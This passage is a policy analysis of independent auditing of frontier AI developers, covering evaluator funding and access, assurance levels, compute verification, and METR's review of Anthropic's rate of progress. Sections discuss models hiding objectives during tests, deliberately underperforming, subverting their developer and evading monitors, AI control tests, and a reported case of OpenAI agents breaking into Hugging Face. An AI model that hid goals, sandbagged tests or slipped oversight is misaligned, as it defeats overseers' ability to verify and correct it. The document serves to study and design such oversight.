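### Who pays AI evaluators and lets them in

Most outside evaluators of frontier models sign contracts with the companies they evaluate. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* quotes Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of California's state assembly, on what evaluators tell her: "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." A developer unhappy with a report can end the contract, or keep paying but give the evaluator less access next time.

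METR deals with the first of these pressures by refusing payment from developers for its evaluations, though it does accept access to their models and free tokens to run them. This policy removes the fee as a reason to be lenient. But METR still can't examine an unreleased model without an invitation, and a large evaluation can use tokens that a nonprofit would struggle to buy. Donors have to cover the salaries, so the amount of auditing depends on what they will fund. A legal right of access would do more for METR's independence than a different source of income.

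AVERI, a nonprofit that works on standards for AI audits, has a similar mix of support. *The Launch of AVERI*, by its co-founder Brundage, lists funding from foundations, individual donors, an insurer that specialises in AI, and current and former employees of frontier developers. No donor provides most of the money. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab have offered free use of their models. These ties are less of a problem than they would be for a certifier, because AVERI wants to shape auditing rather than sell audits.

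People also move between developers and auditors. Brundage spent seven years at OpenAI before leaving in October 2024, and that experience is part of what makes him useful. A long ban on moving from developer to auditor would exclude many of the people who know where to look for problems. Moves from auditor to developer are more worrying, because an auditor who hopes for a job at the developer has a reason to be lenient. California's new rules bar individual auditors from seeking such a job during the audit but not afterwards.

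Auditors can also lose their independence without changing jobs. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive proposed placing outside evaluators inside frontier companies. Maurice Chiodo of Cambridge University, who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko (*Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*) that auditors with a desk and an invitation to Friday drinks soon find it hard to criticise their new friends. Bank regulators and accountants face the same problem and often address it by replacing team members at staggered intervals, but this requires spare staff, and AI auditing has very few.

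### The shortage of qualified people

Chiodo thinks an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team, because it cannot audit work that none of its members understands. Few people have both the technical skills and knowledge of governance, and Kahn (2026) reports in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* that AI companies often hire those who do. To address this shortage, Brundage proposes mixed teams drawn from accounting firms, security testers, AI safety nonprofits and universities.

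AVERI's budget gives a rough idea of the cost. It was raising $13 million to employ 14 people for two years, or about $460,000 per person per year including all other expenses. At that rate, 20 auditors for each of five developers would cost about $46 million a year, which the developers could easily afford. Finding 100 people whom the developers had not already hired would be much harder, and mandating audits too early would probably lead to weak ones.

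Brundage also worries that a deadline could lead to large numbers of poor audits. He expects demand from insurers, investors and large customers to help the auditing profession grow before the law requires audits. But these buyers may not want what a regulator wants. An insurer cares about losses it would have to pay for, and much of the damage from a catastrophe might be uninsured.

### Three ways to hire an auditor

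Who chooses the auditor and who pays are separate decisions, and proposals for AI combine them differently.

| Arrangement | Advantage | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| The developer chooses and pays | Quick to set up; the developer is more likely to cooperate | The auditor can lose the client by reporting bad news |
| The developer chooses and a pool pays | The fee no longer comes from the client | The developer can still shop for a lenient auditor |
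| The state assigns and a levy on developers pays | The developer cannot shop around or withhold the fee | The result depends on the skill and impartiality of officials |

Illinois has chosen the first arrangement. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compares this kind of system to the market for bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could shop for the rating they wanted. According to Jefferson Public Radio, she wants companies and governments to pay evaluators from a common pool, an idea Anthropic has also endorsed.

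The evidence from Gujarat suggests that a pool alone would only partly solve the problem. A developer that chose its own auditor could still prefer one known for leniency, and the auditor would still want to be chosen again. As a partial remedy, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators have signed a letter proposing that developers admit several evaluation groups, each with the same access as the company's own safety staff and full control over what it writes. A developer would find it harder to hide a problem from several groups than from one, but the scheme would quickly use up the few auditors available.

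Having the state assign auditors goes furthest towards ending the conflict of interest. California's expert group recommended that the state consider this in a report delivered in November, according to CalMatters. Officials might still choose auditors who lack the right expertise, such as accountants to judge a cyberattack test. A government could also send hostile auditors to companies it disliked or friendly ones to companies it favoured. A developer may cooperate only as much as it must with an auditor it didn't want. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jefferson Public Radio that legal mandates in general can make it harder for assessors to win the cooperation they need for deeper changes.

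A compromise could avoid the worst of this. The regulator would publish a list of accredited auditors for each kind of figure and choose one from it. The developer could object only on stated grounds, such as a conflict of interest or a security risk. The appointment would last two or three years, and the developer could not end it early. The fee would come from a compulsory levy. Until there are enough auditors to choose from, the regulator could let developers hire their own but require them to get its approval before dismissing one.

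### Auditing the auditors

All of these arrangements still need someone to check the auditor's work. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, the United States created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit that decides who may audit listed companies and investigates and fines those auditors. Brundage wants a similar body for AI, which could pay more than the government does and withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Duflo and colleagues note that Congress did not go as far as making companies change auditors regularly, although three former SEC chairmen supported the idea.

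The oversight body would need its own technical staff to repeat some of the measurements, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart could do this, since both already test models and don't compete for audit contracts. If the oversight body reviewed only the auditors' paperwork, it could make the same mistake as MRDI at Busang.

AI has no professional association that can expel careless signers, so the regulator or this new body would have to discipline them. Personal liability is harder to get right while auditors are scarce. If an honest mistake about what a model can do could ruin a signer, competent people would refuse to sign or would qualify every conclusion until it was useless. The American rule for experts named in share registrations is a better model, because a signer who investigated reasonably has a defence. Brundage would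 add legal protection for auditors who report findings the company does not want to hear.

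## Deciding what the auditor may see and what the audit may conclude

An independent and competent certifier can still sign a conclusion that the evidence doesn't support. Accountants limit this risk by telling readers which of two kinds of assurance they are giving. For limited assurance, they mostly ask managers questions and look for figures that don't fit together, then report only that they found nothing to suggest the figures are wrong by enough to matter. For reasonable assurance, they test the underlying records, ask outsiders such as banks to confirm them, and state positively, though without promising certainty, that the figures are right in all important respects.

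Suppose a developer reports that it trained a model with 8.8 × 10²⁵ operations. For limited assurance, a certifier might interview the engineers, read their method and check that the company's chips could have done that much work in the time. For reasonable assurance, the certifier would take the usage logs directly from the computing clusters, recalculate the total and compare it with the bills. The certifier might sign for the same number in either case, so a regulator needs to know which level of assurance the signature represents.

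### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues divide audits of frontier developers into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain, and in setting dates for the top two levels, they assumed that large investments would begin soon after January 2026.

| Level | Length | Access | Cost | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, with safeguards on and off; a few internal documents | $300,000–$600,000 | Already |
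| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months at least | Some model internals; samples of training logs; records of compute use; interviews with staff | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 (high) | Several years | All models and training data; any system, process or decision; all relevant staff | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027 |
| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous | All of the above, plus tamper-evident logs, the chips themselves and inspections at short notice | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027 |

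At AAL-1, the auditor takes most of what the company says on trust. An auditor could conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. The audit could miss abilities that appear only with skilled elicitation, models the company didn't mention, and deliberate concealment. METR (2026) had roughly this access when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. OpenAI let METR query the final model and a version without safeguards, showed it the model's raw written reasoning, and answered a questionnaire. METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published text. Brundage and colleagues accept that some professions would not call work at this level an audit.

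An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on evidence it gathers itself. It repeats a sample of the company's tests, looks for signs that the model underperformed on purpose, and checks that the model it tested is the one in use. It can conclude that the company ran its tests as described and followed its own release procedure. This level should catch carelessness and cherry-picked results. But the auditor assumes that its samples are representative and that the company is not actively deceiving it, so the company could still hide a whole training run.

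At AAL-3, everything the company does is in scope, and the auditor follows major decisions as the company makes them. The auditor could conclude that no undisclosed training run exceeded an agreed size. Most attempts at concealment would fail, but a company might still hide something by tampering with the monitoring system or colluding with others. Brundage and colleagues say a very sceptical party still wouldn't rely on this level when the stakes are extremely high.

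AAL-4 assumes that the company has plenty of resources and is trying to cheat. Several teams work independently, inspect sites without warning, take sample chips apart to look for tampering, and offer rewards to whistleblowers. The idea comes from arms control, and Brundage and colleagues think it might one day serve to verify an agreement between the United States and China. A completely new method of evasion could still defeat AAL-4.

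They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies, such as those that had, in the past year, built a system no more than three months behind the best. They don't say when a regulator should require the top two levels. When they wrote, they considered the lower of the two very difficult and the higher one infeasible. Their cost estimate for those levels looks low. At the roughly $460,000 per person in AVERI's budget, $5 million a year would employ about 11 people, which is not many for monitoring a frontier developer continuously.

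A regulator can choose a level based on the conclusion it needs. AAL-1 access is enough to confirm a model's score on a given test. To conclude that the developer didn't omit worse results, the auditor needs the internal test records available at AAL-2. Only AAL-3 supports the conclusion that no other model crossed a compute threshold, because a sample chosen with the company's help can't rule out such a model.

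If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors may. They also want conclusions to lapse when the facts behind them change. An auditor might review the company's governance once or twice a year, examine each training run or serious incident as it happens, and use automated checks for settings that can change daily.

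### Evaluators inside the company

AI companies began offering deeper access before they had a legal duty to grant it. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, the essay's first proposed step was to place independent evaluators inside frontier companies, with continuing access much like an employee's. They would check whether the company followed its safety practices, report incidents and assess how its models behaved. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its competitors. Outlook India reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it a good idea and said OpenAI would adopt it too.

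This went well beyond Anthropic's earlier proposal in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which would have required a developer only to engage at least one qualified evaluator to publish a review of its evaluations and risk reports. Later in September, executives of six companies, including Google and Meta, signed a White House document promising to work with an external auditor or evaluator. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes the steps in that document as voluntary.

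Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom US bank regulators station inside large banks. But those supervisors work for the government, and the bank can't dismiss them, whereas evaluators have to negotiate their terms with the companies. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets. The parties also discussed having company employees watch the evaluators at work, which could discourage staff from speaking freely, and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once, which would make it harder to staff evaluations from an already small group of experts. Anthropic told Reuters that the account did not match all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full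 text of reports.

By early December evaluators had agreed to at least six engagements:

| Evaluator | Company | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report | Needs approval to publish |
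| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developer | Four months; OpenAI chooses which staff it may speak to |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Only that run |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no publishing of results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

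METR has the widest access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute publicly without revealing the redacted content. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. On Brundage and colleagues' scale, this arrangement looks like AAL-2 with some features of AAL-3.

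The restriction on model architecture would matter if a regulator wanted METR to certify training compute. To calculate the number of operations from the model, METR would need to know how many parameters the model uses on each token, and the restriction probably covers that information. METR could still calculate the number from the chips' activity records, but it could not check the result against a second estimate.

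OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that short pilots without access to the company's internal chat don't fulfil Altman's pledge. He points out that none of the four arrangements covers whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, which was one of the main purposes of the original idea. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI must approve each member of the research team. OpenAI describes the access as deep, and said in a post quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* that assessors would get "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code and training data. Both descriptions can be accurate, because assessors can have deep access for one question and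 still see little of the rest of the company.

Apollo can't publish information based on conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. This rule protects OpenAI from gossip, but it also means the company can keep an employee's account of a problem from the public when Apollo has no other evidence.

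Auditors also need enough time to use their access. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, three outside researchers investigated inside the company. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI first gave them two days on site, and they ended up spending six. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than human researchers'. Auditors should therefore report how much of the available evidence a person read.

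### Checking a figure without handing over the data

Evidence that helps a regulator judge a model can also help a competitor copy it. Companies planning a merger face a similar problem, and often let a separate team read sensitive documents in a sealed "clean room". Brundage and colleagues suggest using clean rooms for AI audits too, along with testing environments in which the developer can't watch the auditor's tests. A developer that saw the tests could train its next model on them.

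Technical methods could reduce how much the auditor has to see. One uses secure hardware, meaning a chip with a protected area whose contents even the chip's operator can't read. The chip produces a signed record, called an attestation, of which program it ran on which data. An "attestable audit" of a capability score would work like this:

1. The developer registers a fingerprint of the model with the regulator. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the weights, and changing any weight changes the code.
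2. The developer loads the encrypted weights into the protected area, and the auditor loads the encrypted questions. Neither can read what the other has loaded.
3. The chip calculates fingerprints of the weights, the questions and the test program, runs the test, and signs the fingerprints together with the score.
4. The regulator checks the signature using a key from the chip's manufacturer, and compares the model's fingerprint with the registered one.

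The test needs little extra computation. Most of the cost is engineering, because a frontier model runs on many chips at once, and all the chips and the connections between them need protection. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this kind of evaluation on Nvidia's H100 chips, but only with small systems that were not in commercial use.

An attestation proves that these weights got this score on this test, but not that the developer uses the same weights elsewhere, unless the chips that serve customers and staff also produce attestations. It also doesn't show that the test was good. If the auditor chose weak instructions for the model, the chip will still sign the resulting score, even though it is too low. An auditor who wants to try something new halfway through has to load another program, and the developer will want to inspect that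 program first in case it leaks the weights. Everyone involved also has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

Cryptographic proofs remove the need to trust the manufacturer. The developer publishes a commitment, which ties the developer to one set of weights without revealing them. The auditor then sends questions, and the developer runs the model and computes a proof that the answers came from the committed weights. The auditor can check the proof with far less computation than running the model takes, and a "zero-knowledge" proof reveals nothing about the weights beyond what the answers reveal.

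Producing the proof is expensive. The extra work depends on the method, but assume that it multiplies the computation by 1,000. A 200-question test of a model with 4 × 10¹¹ parameters, writing 10,000 tokens per answer, takes about

2 × 4 × 10¹¹ × 10,000 × 200 = 1.6 × 10¹⁸ operations.

The proof would take 1.6 × 10²¹ operations, or roughly an hour on 1,000 H100 chips if they could share the work efficiently. Proving a whole training run of 4.8 × 10²⁵ operations would take 4.8 × 10²⁸ operations, nearly 50 times the figure David Sacks gave for training leading models. Proofs are therefore plausible for test scores, but not for training if they require that much computation.

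Zero-knowledge proofs can be applied to training compute in a way that takes less computation. A developer could commit to the usage record of every computing job and prove that the records add up to less than a threshold, without revealing any single record. Adding up records takes so little computation that the proof would be practical even if it took a thousand times as much. But the proof covers only the addition, so it would still be valid if the developer entered false records or left some out.

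### Repeating part of a training run

An auditor can check that training records are true by repeating some of the training. While the model trains, the developer regularly saves a copy of its weights, known as a checkpoint, and sends the auditor a fingerprint of each one, which stops the developer from inventing a different history later. The developer also keeps the data, the code and a record of the random choices made during training. Afterwards, the auditor picks some stretches of training, reruns each from its starting checkpoint, and checks that the result matches the next checkpoint.

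Take the 50-day run on 30,000 chips from the earlier compute example, divided into 1,000 equal stretches. Repeating 30 of them costs 3% of the original computation, or about 1.1 million chip-hours. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, that is about $2.2 million. If the developer had misdescribed 100 of the 1,000 stretches, the chance of catching at least one would be

1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96%.

If it had misdescribed only one, the chance would be 3%. The auditor can raise this chance by choosing stretches where the weights changed more than usual, since undeclared extra training would often show up there.

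Repeating a stretch of training confirms what the developer did and how many operations it took. The resulting weights won't match perfectly, because chips round numbers as they calculate and small differences in the order of additions can change the result slightly. The auditor has to allow some difference, and a developer could hide small changes within that allowance. The auditor also needs the weights and the data, so the work would have to take place at the developer's site or inside secure hardware.

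### Declared and undeclared work

All three methods check work that the developer has declared. A developer could pass every one of them and still train a second, more dangerous model that it never mentions. To find undeclared work, the auditor needs evidence that accounts for everything the company's chips did.

Brundage and colleagues call this compute accounting. It extends the comparison of chip records with declared training from one project to the whole company. A company with 100,000 H100 chips can perform about 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days if the chips run at 40% of their maximum speed. If the declared jobs account for 95% of that, the unexplained 5% is about 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations. That is too little for a model above the American states' threshold but enough for one above the EU's. With a million chips, the same 5% would be about 1.5 × 10²⁶, which exceeds both thresholds. As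 a company adds chips, its accounting has to become more precise to rule out a hidden model of the same size.

A developer could also disguise training as other work, such as serving customers. An auditor could detect this by rerunning random jobs from the logs and checking that the declared model produces the recorded outputs. If the chips had been used for training instead, the recorded outputs would be missing or wouldn't match the rerun.

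The hardest case is a chip the auditor doesn't know about. The company might rent computing power under another name or use a data centre in another country. Logs from the declared chips wouldn't show this, so the auditor would need purchase records, cloud providers' bills, electricity use, inspections or a tip from an employee. Brundage and colleagues propose rewards for whistleblowers who report unaccounted computing power. They consider compute accounting technically challenging and expect auditors at the lower levels to take claims about compute largely on trust. An auditor can therefore confirm the size of a declared run in an AAL-1 or AAL-2 report, but should not conclude in it that the developer's list of runs is complete.

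### Whether tests can show that a model is safe

Even with a complete list of models, an auditor may be unable to rule out the dangers that most concern a regulator. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that tests of a model's behaviour can't show that it has no hidden objectives. A model that hides an objective during testing leaves the same record as one that never had it. They limit the argument to claims that something dangerous is absent, and accept that behavioural tests can show that a model has a capability and can measure its bias and robustness.

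They use "audit gap" to mean the difference between the access that a law's evidence requires and the access that independent evaluators can get. They place both on a scale from observing a model's behaviour, to reading documents, to seeing some or all of the model's internals, to working as part of the state. In an inventory of 21 laws, guidelines and other instruments, they found that the highest-stakes claims required knowledge of a model's internals that evaluators couldn't routinely get. They call a safety claim "fragile", though it may still be true, if an independent party can't reproduce the check or if the evidence doesn't support the conclusion.

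A calculation shows how much the central argument depends on a model hiding its objective perfectly. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that the model has a hidden objective, and the model then passes 100 independent tests.

| How well such models hide it | Chance that the model has one after it passes |
|---|---|
| Perfectly | 10% |
| With a 3% chance of exposure in each test | 0.5% |
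| Half of them perfectly, half with a 3% chance per test | 5.5% |

In the last case, further testing could not reduce the chance below about 5.3%, because the perfect hiders would pass every test. Behavioural evidence is therefore useful against a model that sometimes slips, but nobody can calculate how useful without knowing how likely a slip is. The auditor also cannot assume that good behaviour in a test will continue elsewhere. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans could lose control of AI, told NPR that it is very hard to make test results informative beyond the specific settings of the test.

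Seth and Sankarapu want laws to limit how much weight behavioural evidence can carry, and want evaluators to examine models from the inside. The tools they recommend include linear probes, which are simple programs that learn to recognise a pattern in a model's internal activity, and activation patching, in which a researcher replaces part of that activity and observes how the output changes. They also suggest comparing a model's internals before and after training. In one study they cite, probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones.

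Even those rates wouldn't settle the question. If 100 of a model's million answers were deceptive, the probes would catch nearly all of them but also flag about 10,000 honest answers, so only about one flagged answer in 100 would be deceptive. Researchers also have to build probes from known examples of deception, so a probe that finds nothing may have missed an unfamiliar kind. Behavioural tests have the same problem. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that methods for examining a model's internals are not yet mature enough to close the gap on their own.

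Their reading of the law is also open to question. They say California's SB 53 presupposes evidence from inside the model, yet their summary lists only behavioural tests and documents as the evidence it assumes. The law requires developers to disclose their risk assessments, not to prove that a model has no hidden objectives. The mismatch exists if officials or the public treat a favourable risk assessment as such proof, but more careful wording would remove part of it.

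The best reply to Seth and Sankarapu is that a regulator can ask whether a model could cause harm despite the company's safeguards, rather than whether it wants to. Researchers call this approach AI control. The company assumes that the model is hostile and stages sabotage attempts, as in the oversight tests that Chan and colleagues proposed. If the safeguards caught all of 300 independent attempts, the auditor could say with 95% confidence that they miss no more than about 1% of attempts like those. Behavioural tests can support that conclusion even if the model has a hidden objective.

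This reply works only if the staged attempts are at least as good as those a real model would make. A model that deliberately did badly as the attacker would make the safeguards look better than they are, and a stronger model might find a method that none of the 300 attempts used. The result also no longer holds once the company gives the model new tools or removes a safeguard. AI control thus replaces a claim that tests can't establish with one they can support for a particular model and setting, against attackers of known skill.

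The claims Apollo is assessing at OpenAI are closer to the second kind: that training did not reward models for subverting their developer, that strong tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo can compare these claims with training records, test results, usage logs and staged attempts respectively, although the check on the third claim is only as reliable as the monitoring that produced the logs. None of the four is a claim that the models have no hidden objectives.

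## How METR examined Anthropic's rate of progress

In 2026 METR examined Anthropic's rate of progress more thoroughly than outsiders have examined almost any other uncertain AI metric. It reviewed the company's claims about automated research in May and again in November, when it also published a separate assessment based on 11 weeks of access to internal data. Anthropic gave METR access voluntarily. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) notes that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's board, had not requested an outside review of the company's August risk report.

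### A survey of 16 employees

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. The company used AI research as an early proxy for other fields, reasoning that if Opus 4.6 couldn't easily do the job of an entry-level AI researcher, it was not close to automating research in any key field. Opus 4.6 had already saturated most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, which meant they could no longer rule much out, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

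The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Eleven people chose the lowest answer, "unlikely", which the survey defined as a chance below 50%. Anthropic contacted the other five and then reported that none of the participants thought the model met the threshold.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) lists several problems with this evidence. The lowest answer, "unlikely", covered everything from 0% to 50%, so all 16 employees would have chosen it even if each had privately put the chance at 40%, which is not a very low risk. Employees could also see from the survey's title and opening that Anthropic would use it to rule a stricter safety level in or out, and the key table covered capabilities "we don't expect to see". Anthropic questioned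 only the employees whose answers implied more risk. METR had no reason to think the company had pressed them hard, but it saw only summaries of those conversations.

One of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. In its original review, METR objected that Anthropic had counted this missing answer as a no. Anthropic planned to correct the report, so METR dropped the point from an updated version of its review but still recommended that people read the original.

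METR also found a gap in the argument, because AI could greatly speed up research without fully automating it, for example by running all the experiments while people decided what to study. Even a perfect survey about replacing entry-level researchers would not have ruled out such a speedup.

METR found Anthropic's evidence inadequate but still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. Its own tests supported that conclusion, and customers had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field. A regulator should ask auditors to assess a developer's conclusion and its evidence separately, because a developer can be right for reasons that will not hold for its next model.

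METR recommended a larger survey with neutral wording and an option for chances below 1%. It also wanted Anthropic to report measures that would reveal acceleration earlier, such as how quickly its algorithms were becoming more efficient. METR received such data in its next investigation.

### Eleven weeks with internal data

Four METR researchers carried out the second investigation between 12 August and 29 October 2026. They wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration came from AI, and whether anything would soon slow it down. According to the summary that thezvi quotes, Anthropic gave them:

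- benchmark scores for internal models, with sample tasks and the amount AI agents spent on them
- historical data on the efficiency of its algorithms, data and hardware
- figures for training compute in many areas of research
- headcounts, and records of which employees had contributed to which advances
- staff surveys, counts of code written, and spending on running AI agents
- internal analyses, and documents about research that AI had done autonomously.

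METR also conducted about 15 interviews with key staff, on topics agreed in advance that excluded the most sensitive subjects. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld relevant information that it considered too sensitive to share. METR could not publish the detailed description of what it had received, only a summary.

METR saw far more than most outside evaluators do, and roughly what an auditor would need for moderate assurance. But it depended on Anthropic for its data. Two Anthropic researchers, whom METR considered the company's best-informed staff on measuring acceleration, collected much of the material, analysed it and commented on METR's work. Their help made it possible to complete the investigation in 11 weeks. Because METR relied on them, however, its assessment is better evidence about how to interpret Anthropic's records than about whether those records are complete.

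### Two ranges for the rate of progress

METR published two estimates of the acceleration, and they are easy to confuse.

| | Growth of the index | METR's overall judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate | 1.9 times the earlier rate | About twice the earlier rate |
| Range | 1.5 to 2.8 | 1.3 to 3 |
| Quantity | Growth in the AECI, Anthropic's capability index, since October 2025 | Improvement on well-specified tasks as of October 2026 |
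| Earlier period | Before October 2025 | March 2024 to October 2025 |
| Basis | A statistical analysis of test scores | All the evidence METR saw, including what Anthropic redacted |
| Meaning of the range | A 95% confidence interval | Values that would not surprise METR |

The first range is a calculation that anyone with the scores could repeat. It is wide mainly because the faster period covers only a year and few models. The second range is the researchers' opinion, and METR did not attach a probability to it. It is wider because it also allows for the possibility that the index is a poor measure of what the models can do.

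METR said its judgement could be wrong in either direction. The German version of its summary, reproduced in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, says that besides the index's focus on easily checked tasks, unusually slow progress at Anthropic from 2023 to 2025 could make the acceleration look larger than it is. The true acceleration could also be larger than METR's estimate, because some growth rates had recently risen further and the index had sometimes understated real-world effects. As an example of such understatement, Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports METR's observation that AI's scores on mathematics tests have not accelerated much, even as AI solves problems that defeated mathematicians for decades.

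The choice of range matters if a rule takes effect when the rate of progress has doubled. Treating the confidence interval as a rough probability distribution gives about a 40% chance that the index was growing at more than twice its earlier rate. METR's overall judgement is centred on a doubling, which suggests roughly even odds. A regulator could defend using either estimate, but it would have to choose one before seeing the results.

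METR repeated the index analysis with other statistical methods, different benchmarks and some models left out, and almost every version still gave a factor of about two. The philosopher Toby Ord objected that Anthropic's Mythos models came from a much larger training run, which often brings a one-off jump in capability. After allowing for such a jump, he found that progress was only about 1.4 times as fast as before. His estimate implies that the jump added the equivalent of roughly half a year of ordinary progress in the past year, and that this gain may not recur.

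Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the test scores were the main evidence Anthropic had left unredacted, not METR's main reason for its conclusion. This is a reasonable defence of METR's judgement, but it does not help anyone outside Anthropic decide whether Ord is right about the scores. Anthropic's acceleration also looks smaller when its models are compared with other companies' models instead of its own earlier ones. METR thought Anthropic might have been catching up, or that its models might have been less tuned to the tests than its rivals'. The economist Karthik Tadepalli expected to cast doubt on the finding but was convinced after checking it against public data.

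### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Anthropic was using more compute every year, but that growth had not sped up enough to explain the change.

METR estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026, but considered the number very uncertain. The timing is consistent with AI being a cause, since progress sped up in October 2025, about when Claude became able to write code unsupervised for hours. Staff also described working differently, and one told METR that people could now "spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". According to Rodriguez, hiring, new data or a breakthrough could have started the acceleration but would not explain why it lasted. METR accepted that causes other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025.

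Anthropic had given a different explanation in April, in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the technical document published with the model. It attributed the gains it could identify to human research, based on interviews with the people responsible, who said that the AI models available at the time had not helped much. *Claude Mythos #3*, by thezvi, quotes Anthropic as calling this its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it was "least able to substantiate publicly". The two explanations are compatible, because Anthropic was describing advances made before anyone could use Mythos Preview for research. Outsiders can't check either explanation, because Anthropic also redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80%.

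The 80% figure affects what "twice as fast" means. Suppose progress is now at 2.0 times its earlier rate and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. Without AI, progress would be at 1.2 times the earlier rate, so AI makes research 2.0 / 1.2 ≈ 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. A rule that applies when progress is twice as fast as last year would now apply, but a rule that applies when progress is twice as fast as at a company using no AI would not. Anthropic has used the comparison with no AI. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) says the company believed in August that AI assistance was not yet making its research twice as fast.

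METR found no sign that a shortage of algorithms, compute or data would hold back progress over the next 12 months. Its view of these bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information, so it had little confidence in this finding. Anthropic redacted the supporting analysis.

### Why METR discounted the staff polls

Anthropic staff reported the 12-fold productivity gain in informal polls on the company's internal Slack. The figure was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Infobae reports that METR considered the answers very weak evidence because employees had put little effort into them and individual productivity is not the same as the company's rate of progress.

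The second reason can account for most of the difference between 12 and 2. Suppose AI lets a researcher do half of a project 12 times as fast, while the other half takes as long as before. The whole project is then finished

1 / (0.5 + 0.5/12) ≈ 1.8 times as fast.

If the gain on the first half were sixfold, the figure would be 1.7. Employees could therefore honestly report that their gains had doubled when the whole project had sped up by only 8%.

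Averages can also mislead. *wunan's shortform* cites an earlier survey, published with Claude Opus 4.5, in which heavy users reported a median gain of 2x and a mean of more than 3x. A few very high answers can produce a gap like that, so a company that reports staff surveys should publish the whole distribution.

METR had its own reasons to distrust self-reports. In a randomised trial in early 2025, it let experienced open-source developers use AI on some tasks and not on others. Afterwards they believed AI had made them 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer with it. A task that took 100 minutes without AI would have taken them about 119 minutes with it, and they would have believed it took about 80. An error of that size would not by itself explain the Slack poll results, since correcting for it would only reduce 12 to about 8.

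The trial is now mostly of historical interest because the tools have improved so much. METR started a second experiment in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools, but concluded that its results were unreliable. METR's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) explains that the main problem was selection, because some developers no longer wanted to take part if it meant doing tasks without AI. These were probably the people AI helped most, so METR expected the results to understate the benefit and redesigned the experiment. A regulator that ordered a randomised trial inside a frontier company would face the same problem, and a fair comparison would become harder to find as employees came to depend more on AI.

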